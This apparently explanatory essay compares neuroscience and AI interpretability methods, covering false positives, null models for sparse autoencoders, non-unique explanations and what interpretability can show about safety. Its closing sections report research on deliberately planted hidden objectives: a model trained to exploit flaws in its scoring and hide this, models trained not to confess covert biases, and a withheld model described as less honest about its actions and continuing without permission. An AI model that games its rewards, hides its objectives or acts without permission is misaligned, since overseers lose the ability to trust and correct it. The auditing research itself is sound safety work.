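Kyllmann and Keesey defend connectomes by comparing them to genomes, which are valuable mainly for what other researchers do with them. For example, Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used wiring alone to predict that certain cells in the fly's visual system detect the orientation of edges. Recordings from living flies later confirmed the prediction for Dm3 cells. In another case, a simulation of the fly's nerve cord suggested that an untested neuron, DNb08, could make the legs move rhythmically. When researchers activated the neuron with light, they did, though not as they do in walking.

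These discoveries would have been very difficult without a map, since a fly has about 1,300 neurons that, like DNb08, carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. But a review naturally collects the predictions that worked, so it can't show how often such predictions succeed. Shiu and colleagues' test of 106 cell types is more informative about this because they also reported the failures. Kyllmann and Keesey themselves write that wiring has been necessary but rarely sufficient.

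Most of these successes combined the wiring with measurements of activity or behaviour. In the worm, the signal-propagation atlas predicted spontaneous activity better than anatomy did. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) argues that researchers will likewise have to stimulate the fly's neurons to measure how effectively signals spread through its brain. The equivalent for an artificial network is to publish each feature's label together with the effect of changing that feature.

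Open data have allowed people outside the original projects to use and check the results. FlyWire began with microscope images that another team had made public. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) compares a new model of the worm with Randi and colleagues' measurements, and *BrainWideBench* (2026) turns the International Brain Laboratory's recordings into a test for models of neural activity. The recordings were chosen partly because the laboratories shared protocols and equipment, which makes animals easier to compare. Labels for artificial neurons need similar standards, because a label's score depends on the test passages and on the model that makes the estimates. Anyone can examine Gemma Scope 2, but Anthropic has not released Claude 3 Sonnet or its dictionaries.

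The most direct way to check a map is to make a second one and compare them. When researchers compared FlyWire with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain, the strong connections largely agreed, but they couldn't reliably match about a third of the earlier map's cell types. The problem is worse for sparse autoencoders. In the Llama 3 8B test, most features did not reappear when the autoencoder was trained with a different random seed.

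Having a question before collecting the data also helps. *What connectomics can learn from genomics* (2021) advises neuroscientists to ask questions while making a map instead of waiting until it is complete. FlyWire partly worked this way, since the laboratories that did much of the early proofreading began with the neurons they wanted to study.

Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, so Templeton and colleagues checked how many had a feature of their own. Even in the largest dictionary of features, they found one for only about 60%. The dictionaries tended to lack features for concepts that were rare in the training text. The researchers could measure this gap because they had a list of boroughs to check against, but nobody has a similar list of the dangerous things a model might know.

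## How often do the methods find explanations that are false or not unique?

A catalogue of features can omit some of what a model has learned and include entries that don't describe anything it has learned. Researchers can test how easily a method produces such false entries by applying it to a null model, a comparison system that lacks the mechanism in question. The best-known null model comes from brain imaging.

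### False findings in brain imaging

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. A simple analysis found that 16 of 8,064 voxels seemed to respond to the photographs.

The problem was the number of tests. A threshold of p < 0.05 lets through 5% of the tests in which there is nothing to find, so 1,000 such tests produce about

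1,000 × 0.05 = 50

findings. Bennett and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 0.001, but even this lets through about eight of 8,064 voxels on average. (Neighbouring voxels share noise, so false positives come in groups and their number varies a lot.) The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 tests it becomes 0.00005, and the chance of even one false positive falls to about 5%. When Bennett and colleagues applied standard corrections, the salmon's activity disappeared.

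Circular analysis exaggerates effects in a different way. Suppose a researcher searches the brain for voxels whose activity correlates with people's anxiety, keeps those that reach p < 0.001, and reports their correlation in the same data. With 16 participants, only correlations of at least 0.74 reach that threshold, so every voxel the researcher keeps will show a correlation that high, even if the true correlation is zero everywhere. Edward Vul and colleagues (2009) surveyed researchers who had reported surprisingly high correlations between brain activity and personality or emotion, and more than half had calculated them this way. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2009) found at least one circular analysis in 42% of the fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008.

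The remedy is to choose the voxels with one part of the data and measure the effect with another. Similarly, if someone picks the best of 100,000 SAE features for detecting a concept, they should measure its accuracy on data they didn't use to pick it.

A correction can also fail because it relies on a wrong assumption. Imaging researchers often look for clusters of active voxels and accept a cluster if it is larger than noise would produce. Anders Eklund and colleagues (2016) tested this approach on scans of 499 healthy people at rest. They repeatedly compared random groups drawn from these people, so a correct method would have reported a difference only 5% of the time. With some common settings, the standard software reported one up to 70% of the time. The software assumed that the correlation between noise in different voxels falls off faster with distance than it does, so it underestimated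 the size of the clusters that noise can produce.

Finally, competent analysts can draw different conclusions from the same data. Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people making gambling decisions and asked them to test nine hypotheses. No two teams analysed the data the same way. For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported an effect, compared with about 6% for three others and between 21% and 37% for the remaining five. The teams' maps of brain activity were often more alike than their conclusions, which suggests that some of the disagreement arose when they used the maps to decide whether each hypothesis was supported.

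### Explanations of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, argues that interpretability needs similar checks. Its main demonstration uses a version of BERT with random weights, which can't have learned anything. The researchers ran 300 texts from film reviews through it and looked for activity that correlated with whether the review was positive. They deliberately didn't correct for multiple tests, and they found some correlations at p < 0.05 that the correction should remove. A probe for sentiment also did better than guessing, which the correction doesn't fix.

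The probe can work because even a random network gives each word its own vector, and later layers retain traces of these vectors. If "awful" occurs mostly in bad reviews, a probe can learn to detect its trace.

The paper distinguishes four ways for an explanation to fail:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| **Estimation error**: the result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings, or lacks a statistical correction. | Fifty findings from 1,000 tests of noise |
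| **Misspecification**: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. | Describing the circle of weekdays with a single direction |
| **Non-identifiability**: incompatible explanations fit equally well. | Two redundant heads, either of which could be "the" circuit |
| **Mismatch**: the researcher measures something other than what the claim is about. | Citing a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network uses what the probe reads |

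The random-BERT result combines estimation error and mismatch. To guard against such results, the researchers propose running the same analysis on many random networks and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 100 random networks, the lowest possible value is about 0.01. Twenty are enough to get below 0.05.

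In this test, probes for sentiment easily beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but none did significantly better than probes of the random networks. The trained model's advantage grew in later layers, so BERT may well compute something about sentiment, but the probes' accuracy was weak evidence that it does. In a similar test with parts of speech, only the middle layers passed.

The null model determines what such a comparison can show. Randomising all the weights tests whether training made any difference. Keeping the trained word vectors and randomising the rest tests whether the later layers add anything to them. Shuffling the labels tests only whether the activity is related to the labels at all, and the random BERT would pass that test.

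For example, the researchers trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Probes on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance. After the vectors passed through random layers, this fell to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network. If the researchers had compared the trained layers with guessing instead, they would have credited those layers with information that was already in the word vectors.

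In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. They randomised a trained classifier's weights one layer at a time, starting with the last layer. Some kinds of map changed, as they should, but others, including the popular guided backpropagation, stayed much the same even after several layers had been randomised. These maps mostly trace edges in the picture, so they can outline a bird convincingly even when the network can no longer recognise one.

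### Which SAE scores notice training?

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. A language model described a sample of the features, then used each description to judge which words activated the feature. In the largest model, the description scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The SAEs also often reconstructed activity about as accurately in the random versions as in the trained ones. In the smallest models, the random versions had lower description scores.

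The scores aren't meaningless, because they fell almost to chance in a control where each word got a new random vector every time it occurred. But they don't show how much a feature owes to training. A different measure did, namely how widely a feature's activation is spread over different words:

entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on word *i*. A feature that responds to one word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In the trained models entropy increased in later layers, while in the random ones it stayed lower. The random networks had features for single words such as "trainers" and "papers", whereas one feature in a trained network responded to phrases about economic development.

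A description like "the word *papers*" may be true of a random network, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned a concept. Heap and colleagues therefore argue that a high average score doesn't prove that SAEs have found anything of interest in a trained model. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing of interest there.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. They first tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variance. However, three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

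The researchers then trained SAEs on real language models while holding the features' directions at or near random values. These restricted SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for automatic descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

The closest matches came mostly from the mildest restriction, which left training plenty of room to improve the features. It required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Such a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of the main model studied typically have a similarity of about 0.02. SAEs with completely fixed random directions did much worse at reconstruction (0.58 against 0.85)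 and somewhat worse at editing.

But even those SAEs could match ordinary ones at detecting a concept with a single feature. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, not a judgment of SAEs.

Other methods have done better at distinguishing trained networks from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for readable features in a model's individual dimensions, without an SAE. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the search scored 0.80 on the trained Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.61 on a version with random weights. The gap was about as large in two other models. Each comparison used one random network, so the formula above could not give a p-value below 0.5, but similar gaps in all three models are still decent evidence that the search finds something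 training produced.

A null model for a circuit can consist of other parts of the same trained network. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from physics experiments. A circuit of six of its 16 attention heads scored 0.953 on its own. Of 200 random sets of six heads, eight did at least as well, which gives a p-value of 9/201, or about 0.045. But there are 8,008 possible sets of six heads, and if 4% of them do at least as well as the circuit, about 320 others would pass the same test.

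Each of these comparisons shows either what a method returns when there is nothing to find or how easily a different explanation would have passed. To estimate what share of published explanations are false, we would also need to know how often researchers look for mechanisms that aren't there.

### Many circuits for one rhythm

If hundreds of sets of heads can do the same job, the circuit a researcher reports may be correct but not the only correct one. Neuroscientists face a similar problem, which they call degeneracy, when they study the stomach rhythms of crabs and lobsters. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a small circuit for one of these rhythms, varying the neurons' electrical properties and the strengths of their synapses. About 450,000 versions, or 2%, produced a rhythm within the range measured in real animals, although their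 parameters could be very different.

When different synapse strengths can produce the same rhythm, averaging across animals can give a wrong result. Suppose a rhythm depends only on the product of two synapse strengths, *g*₁ and *g*₂, and is normal when the product is 4. One animal might have strengths of 1 and 4, and another 4 and 1. Averaging the two animals gives strengths of 2.5 and 2.5, whose product is 6.25, so the average describes an animal with an abnormal rhythm. A drug that adds 1 to *g*₁ would also affect the two animals differently, raising the product to 8 in the first and 5 in the second.

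Researchers can't infer an animal's connection strengths from the rhythm alone, but each animal has only one set, and a good enough experiment could measure it. In an artificial network, researchers already know all the weights, yet several explanations may still fit.

### Many explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tried to list every explanation of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR with the rest of the network removed. They could interpret each circuit as a combination of logic gates in 536 ways on average, giving about 45,500 explanations.

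One unit can have two interpretations that both fit every input. Suppose its activation is *x* + *y*, where each input is 0 or 1. If we count an activation of 1 or 2 as "on", the unit computes "*x* or *y*". If we count only 2 as "on", it computes "*x* and *y*".

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that might implement them. They tested each match by copying activity between inputs, as distributed alignment search does. Between them, the two algorithms had 159 different placements that passed perfectly, and each algorithm had at least one.

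The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five units, and no network had just one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but the reduction levelled off after four tasks. These networks are tiny, and nobody knows how the numbers would change in a language model. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

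Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove more generally that if any reversible map is allowed between a network's activity and an algorithm's variables, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it, under fairly mild conditions. Researchers usually allow only linear maps. The conditions are that the possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite, that different inputs produce different activity in every layer, that every output can be reached from every layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables.

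The map can do this because it can carry out the computation itself. Suppose a layer only stores the two inputs (*x*, *y*) and later layers compute their XOR, but someone claims that this layer has already computed it. A nonlinear map can convert (*x*, *y*) into (*x* XOR *y*, *y*) and back again. The state (0, 1) becomes (1, 1) in the new coordinates. If we replace the XOR coordinate with 0, we get (0, 1), which converts back into the state (1, 1). The network then outputs 0, as the claim predicts. The test succeeds for every pair of inputs, even though the layer has not computed XOR.

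The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues tried to map an algorithm for choosing between two names onto Pythia models with random weights, and a flexible enough map reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because a random network can't do the task. Linear maps came close to that accuracy only in the fully trained model. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

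Allowing only linear maps makes the test informative again, but it assumes that networks encode variables linearly, so the test may miss variables encoded in other ways. The paper's title refers to this dilemma, and researchers face the same dilemma when they use flexible probes.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler system that should give the same answers as the network to a chosen set of questions. The questions can include what the network would output if someone changed part of its activity. An explanation's error is then

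error = average over the questions of the difference between the network's answer and the explanation's

A task is identifiable if exactly one of the permitted explanations has the lowest error. Probe accuracy, circuit faithfulness and interchange-intervention accuracy all fit this scheme, though the questions and permitted explanations differ.

The paper gives two reasons why an explanation may not be unique. The first is underspecification, in which many predictive models fit the same data, as often happens with probes and SAEs. Allowing fewer explanations helps, for instance by requiring simpler probes. The second is overdetermination, in which a network has several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone, such as a main attention head and its backup.

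Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't resolve overdetermination. Suppose both parts of the network that outputs max(*a*, *b*) copy the input. A circuit with only *a* is then as simple and faithful as one with only *b*, and any preference that treats the parts alike will leave them tied. Asking what happens when someone changes one part does resolve it, because each circuit ignores the part it leaves out. Adding questions can't add to the set of perfect explanations, but in a large network it may be hard to know which questions to add.

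Some rival explanations also agree at a higher level. "*x* or *y*" and "*x* and *y*" are both coarse descriptions of a unit that counts how many inputs are on, and the count is a better explanation than either. Méloux and colleagues mention a similar case in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This reply may account for many of the 45,500 explanations, but nobody has shown that it accounts for all. It also doesn't help with Sutter and colleagues' maps, which can match a layer to a variable that the layer hasn't computed.

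A more pragmatic reply is that an explanation only has to be useful. Someone who wants to correct a model's mistake may not care which of two explanations is right if both lead to the same successful correction. But explanations whose predictions match on every input tested so far may differ on the next one. Suppose a model refuses some requests, and one explanation is that those requests are harmful, while another is that they contain a trigger word. Both may predict every refusal in the test set, but only the second predicts that the model will comply when someone rephrases a harmful request without that word.

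## Which combinations of evidence establish a claim about a mechanism?

Most claims about mechanisms have several rivals, and one kind of experiment seldom rules them all out. Neuroscientists studying visual motion have worked out most carefully which experiments to combine. They could record from, damage and stimulate the same area of a monkey's brain.

### Criteria for linking neurons to perception

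Parker and Newsome (1998), in *Sense and the Single Neuron*, list what researchers should ideally show before claiming that some neurons play a critical role in a perception:

1. Researchers measure the neurons and the behaviour in directly comparable ways.
2. The neurons respond differently to the stimuli that the animal has to tell apart, while it performs the task.
3. These differences are reliable enough to account for the animal's precision.
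4. When the same stimulus is repeated, fluctuations in firing predict the animal's judgement.
5. Interfering with the neurons' firing changes the judgement.
6. The neurons' firing doesn't depend on which movement the animal uses to answer.
7. Removing some or all of the neurons impairs the perception, even if only slightly or briefly.

### The motion experiments

The main experiments concern MT, the motion area whose silencing impaired monkeys far more than silencing LIP did. A monkey watched a cloud of dots, some of which moved together in one of two opposite directions while the rest moved at random. It then reported the direction by looking at one of two targets. The researchers made the task harder by reducing the share of dots that moved together. About 90% of MT neurons respond best to one direction and little or not at all to its opposite, so they were obvious candidates for the neurons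 that monkeys use to judge direction.

In 1988, Newsome and Paré injected ibotenic acid, which kills neurons, into MT. The monkeys then needed a much larger share of coherent dots to judge the direction of motion, but they could judge the orientation of faint, stationary gratings about as well as before. General damage to vision or motivation would have made them worse at both tasks.

Britten and colleagues (1992) tested whether single neurons carry enough information for the task. They matched the dots' position, speed and directions to the neuron they were recording, and calculated how well an observer could do with only that neuron's spike counts:

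accuracy = P(count for preferred direction > count for opposite direction) + ½ P(equal counts)

Suppose a neuron fires 10 or 12 spikes for its preferred direction and 8 or 11 for the opposite one, with each count equally likely. The preferred direction gives the higher count in three of the four pairs, so the accuracy is 75%. In 216 experiments on three monkeys, the neurons' thresholds were on average close to the monkeys' own.

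This comparison rules out a signal that is real but too weak to matter, but it doesn't show that the animal uses the signal. Parker and Newsome describe a nerve fibre in a person's palm that responded to dents in the skin about ten times smaller than the person could feel, so the information entered the nervous system but didn't affect the person's judgement.

A correlation between a neuron's firing and an animal's choices is evidence about whether the brain uses that neuron's signal to choose. Britten, Newsome and colleagues (1996), in *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, found that a monkey chose a neuron's preferred direction more often when the neuron fired more than usual for the same stimulus. The average neuron predicted 56% of choices, where chance is 50%, and the best predicted about 70%. Variation in the moving dots that made up the stimulus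 didn't explain the relationship. The relationship disappeared when the monkey chose between directions that drove the neuron equally.

The researchers took this as support for the idea that MT neurons contribute directly to the choice, but there are two other explanations. One is shared noise. If *N* neurons each have noise of variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, then

variance of their average = σ² [1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*) ρ]

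If the correlation between neurons' noise (ρ) is 0.1, averaging 100 neurons cuts the noise to about a third, whereas it would fall to a tenth if the neurons were independent. Averaging more neurons reduces it little further. This partly explains why the monkeys didn't perform much better than their single neurons. The correlation also means that a neuron with no influence on the decision can predict it, because it shares noise with neurons that do have influence.

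Choice-related activity could also come from feedback from the decision. In 2009, Nienborg and Cumming found that this activity in area V2 grew during a trial while the stimulus's influence on the choice declined. Feedback could produce this pattern. If the activity reflected only the neurons' sensory contribution to the choice, it would be expected to fade along with the stimulus's influence.

Electrical stimulation addresses both explanations. Salzman and colleagues (1990) passed a weak current through one column of MT neurons with similar preferred directions while the monkey judged the dots, and its choices shifted towards that column's preferred direction. In a later experiment, stimulating an "up" column produced more upward choices, but moving the electrode 0.3 millimetres into a "down" column reversed the effect, which would not happen if the current were only causing a general disturbance.

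The lesion and stimulation experiments together provide much stronger evidence than either alone. Stimulation may create activity that never occurs naturally, but the lesions show that the judgement normally depends on MT. A lesion can't show whether MT supplies information about direction or merely keeps another area working, as Nif does for birdsong. But if MT only kept another area working, there would be no reason to expect stimulating a column to push choices towards that column's preferred direction.

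Even so, Parker and Newsome concluded that nobody had yet completed the whole list for even one task. They also note that one can't tell from the monkeys' answers whether stimulation made them see motion. The conclusion also depends on training. Liu and Pack reported in 2017 that inactivating MT could either severely impair motion judgements or have little detectable effect, depending on what the monkeys had recently practised.

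### Rebuilding a curve detector

In 2020 and 2021, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI similarly combined several methods to study ten units in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seemed to detect curves, each in a different range of orientations. Images optimised to activate the units showed curves, and so did photographs that activated them. Because photographs of curves have other features in common, the researchers also drew artificial curves and varied their angle and curvature. As they rotated a curve, one unit's response fell and the next unit's rose.

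They then worked out the mechanism from the weights. Broadly, earlier units excite a curve detector if they detect lines or simpler curves that lie along its curve, and inhibit it if they detect conflicting orientations. As a final test, they set the weights of an empty network by hand according to this account, and it detected curves too.

Unlike ablation, rebuilding a curve detector from an explanation tests whether the explanation is complete. If the account had left out an essential step, the rebuilt detector would have failed. Its success shows that the described algorithm can detect curves, but the trained units may also do things that the simplified version doesn't. A network could also contain perfect curve detectors without relying on them to recognise objects, so showing that later layers use them requires separate evidence.

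### Principles for networks in general

Hu and colleagues set out six principles that apply to brains and artificial networks alike. Some closely match Parker and Newsome's criteria, while others go beyond them:

| Principle | What researchers should find out | Nearest criterion in Parker and Newsome |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement dependence | How much the result depends on the method | Comparable measurements |
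| Explanatory object | Whether the explanation should be about units, features, circuits or populations | None, since the list starts from neurons |
| Use | Whether later computation relies on the information | Prediction of choices, interference and removal |
| Causal role | What operation a part performs | Independence from the answering movement, in part |
| Organisation | How the parts depend on one another | None |
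| Invariance | What stays the same across conditions and networks | Independence from the answering movement, in part |

Hu and colleagues expect researchers to go through these questions more than once, because an answer to one can change another. They cite, for example, work in which separately trained sparse autoencoders found different features, but together these features occupied reproducible subspaces. This would be a reason to explain the network in terms of the subspaces rather than individual features.

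There may be no single correct way to divide up a network, however. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, would judge a division by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding. They point out that biologists explain the same organism through organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the real one. This view is compatible with Hu and colleagues' principle as long as researchers still test the division they choose.

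Parker and Newsome's list sets stricter quantitative requirements. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time, and the variable that supposedly determines its answer is correct only 70% of the time, something else must be contributing. Interpretability researchers could make this comparison routinely. They have no exact equivalent of predicting choices from random variation in neural activity, because a model's activations are normally the same each time it receives the same input. Rewording the input produces variation, but may also change something else that affects the answer. Researchers therefore have to rely more on direct intervention.

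The evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim:

| Claim about a variable or part | Evidence it needs | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Present** | A decoder reads the variable on new inputs, and does better than on a suitable null model. | Nothing may use it. |
| **Used** | Changing the variable, and as little else as possible, changes the output as predicted. | The change may work through an unnatural pathway. |
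| **Necessary** | Removal impairs the behaviour but not comparable control tasks. | The part may only support the part that does the work. |
| **Sufficient** | Supplying the activity produces the behaviour in a stated context that otherwise lacks it. | The network may normally produce the behaviour differently. |
| **Complete** | The account alone reproduces the behaviour, including errors and the effects of interventions, on new inputs. | A different account may do equally well. |

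The rows do not rank claims from weakest to strongest. A network can use a part without needing it, just as max(*a*, *b*) uses both inputs but, when they are equal, gives the same output if either one is lowered. Sufficiency also depends on context, since stimulating MT biased a judgement about dots that were already on the screen.

### A global workspace in language models?

Global workspace theory holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) claim in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a small set of representations plays a similar functional role in language models. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

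Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates what an activation disposes a model to say. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how small changes in the residual stream **h**_ℓ affect its final state at the same and later tokens, and average this over a thousand prompts:

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂**h**_final / ∂**h**_ℓ

Multiplying an activation by *J*_ℓ and then by the model's output weights gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. This assigns each token a direction in the layer's activity. The proposed workspace, or J-space, consists of combinations of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

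There is good evidence that a model uses these representations. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents "spider" in the J-space, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changes the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked on 70% of 50 two-step questions. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction already contained the answer 8.

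In a further test, the researchers built representations of the intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging activity over prompts that implied the same concept. The part of each representation inside the J-space typically explained only 10–15% of its variance. Swapping this part changed the answer as predicted on 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so on 28%. When the researchers swapped the remainder but held the relevant J-space activity at its original values, the rate fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect seems to have passed through the J-space.

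Another experiment gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in it, but continued the passage in Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. The same information was present in every task, but the swap affected only some of them, which rules out a general disturbance and provides evidence about the information's causal role.

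The evidence of necessity is weaker. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. However, two-step questions may be easier to disrupt in general. A second intervention that impaired the other tasks but not two-step questions would help rule this out.

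The broadcast claim also has mixed support. If many processes read the same representation, one swap from France to China should change the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. It did for that pair, but across 16 questions about various subjects, the predicted answer came first in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101, though a stronger swap is also more likely to create unnatural activity. The model's wiring provides separate evidence. When the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that best relay J-space directions were removed, the model's detection of an artificially inserted concept fell from 54% to 9%. Removing random heads from the same layers did not reduce it.

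Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't found the separate, specialised processors that global workspace theory describes. The broadcasting they observed happens in one pass through the layers, without the brain's feedback loops, and it is unclear whether representations compete for entry as the theory requires. The results are therefore better evidence for a set of reportable and reusable representations than for the full organisation of a global workspace.

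It is also unsettled whether the J-space is the right explanatory object. It covers only concepts that fit in one token, and in some layers the sparse autoencoder features most aligned with it were amplified more than its own directions. Gurnee and colleagues take this to suggest that the lens captures only part of the workspace.

As for invariance, several results hold across different Claude models, but these have the same developer. Hugging Face's *J-Space* makes a start on wider testing by reproducing a small example on an open model. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the brain's workspace, comment on the Anthropic work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They discussed it several times with one of the Anthropic researchers, whose report changed partly in response to their queries. Such scrutiny can improve a study, but it doesn't replace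 an independent replication.

### When agreement is weak evidence

Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and a method supports the claim 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false. One positive result raises the probability to 75%. A positive result from a second method with the same error rates raises it to 90% if the two methods' errors are independent. If the two methods always make the same errors, the probability stays at 75%, even if they look very different.

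When several methods give the same wrong result, the inputs are often the cause. With the template prompts about capitals, for example, probing, ablation and patching could all lead researchers to mistake a head that attends to the fourth word for one that attends to the country. Applying another method to the same prompts would add little evidence.

Shared assumptions can also come from the way researchers describe activity. Reading a concept with the Jacobian lens and swapping it along the lens's directions are different operations, but both depend on the averaged, linear approximation having found the right direction. The lens is also built from effects on the model's output, so some connection with what the model can report is guaranteed, as Gurnee and colleagues recognise. The test with separately built representations is therefore more informative than another successful lens swap,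 because it could have shown that most of the effect came from outside the J-space.

In another experiment, which did not use the lens, they replaced a country's name at the input with a mixture of two countries and tracked the activity through the layers. In early layers the activity followed the proportions of the mixture, but from about 38% of the way through the model it settled close to one country or the other. The start of the workspace, as measured independently with the lens, was at about the same depth. Both measurements could still be wrong about what happens there, but their agreement is unlikely to be an artifact of the lens.

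## What can interpretability evidence support in a claim that an AI system is safe?

A developer might use interpretability to support three claims about a model. The weakest is that the model contains a specific mechanism, such as a feature that causes it to flatter users. A stronger claim is that the developer found and fixed a problem like this. The strongest is that the model contains no dangerous mechanism. One well-tested example is enough to show that a mechanism exists, but researchers would have to know that they had overlooked nothing to rule out every dangerous one.

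Claims about fixes are easy to overstate. Suppose a model flatters users, and its developer retrains it until it stops doing so on the test prompts. The mechanism that produced the flattery may still be there, with a new one counteracting it, just as an edit that makes a model answer "Rome" can leave the stored answer "Paris" in place. The developer should test new prompts and also check whether the old mechanism still affects the output.

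OpenAI faces this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it decided not to release in September 2026. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's explanation that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more inclined to continue without permission. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base. If those models do better on the same tests, that will be evidence of improvement, but the cause of the original behaviour may remain.

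### Why absence is so hard to establish

An explanation can account for nearly everything a model does and still miss a mechanism that makes it dangerous. Suppose a model behaves dangerously on one input in a million. Leaving out the mechanism responsible would hardly change the explanation's average accuracy. A test on 100,000 random inputs would have only about a 10% chance of including a dangerous one, and a 95% chance would require about three million inputs. If the trigger is a phrase that nobody writes by accident, random testing won't find it.

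A complete list of a model's features wouldn't be enough to show that the model is safe, because features that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. Researchers would also need to know what the features do in combination, on inputs nobody has tried yet, and even 100,000 features form about five billion pairs.

Researchers in neuroscience and interpretability don't have an account this complete of any complex system, not even of the 302 neurons in the worm C. elegans. They have come close only with very small networks, such as one trained to do modular addition.

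### Audits with a planted answer

Researchers can estimate how often audits succeed by planting a problem in a model and asking other people to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of four teams that didn't know the objective found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). So auditors can find a hidden objective, but four teams and one model give only a very rough idea of how often. The same people also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

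Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh every time. They gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Some models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

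With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write varied texts for the audited model to continue, and did not examine the audited model's internals. Tools that read or altered the model's activity were less useful. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. Success was lowest on models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training, averaging 22.2%.

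Internal tools did make a large difference in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when users asked about specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs by conversation alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an "activation oracle", a model trained to describe another model's activity in words. But two of the tools that only prompted the model led to 15 successes.

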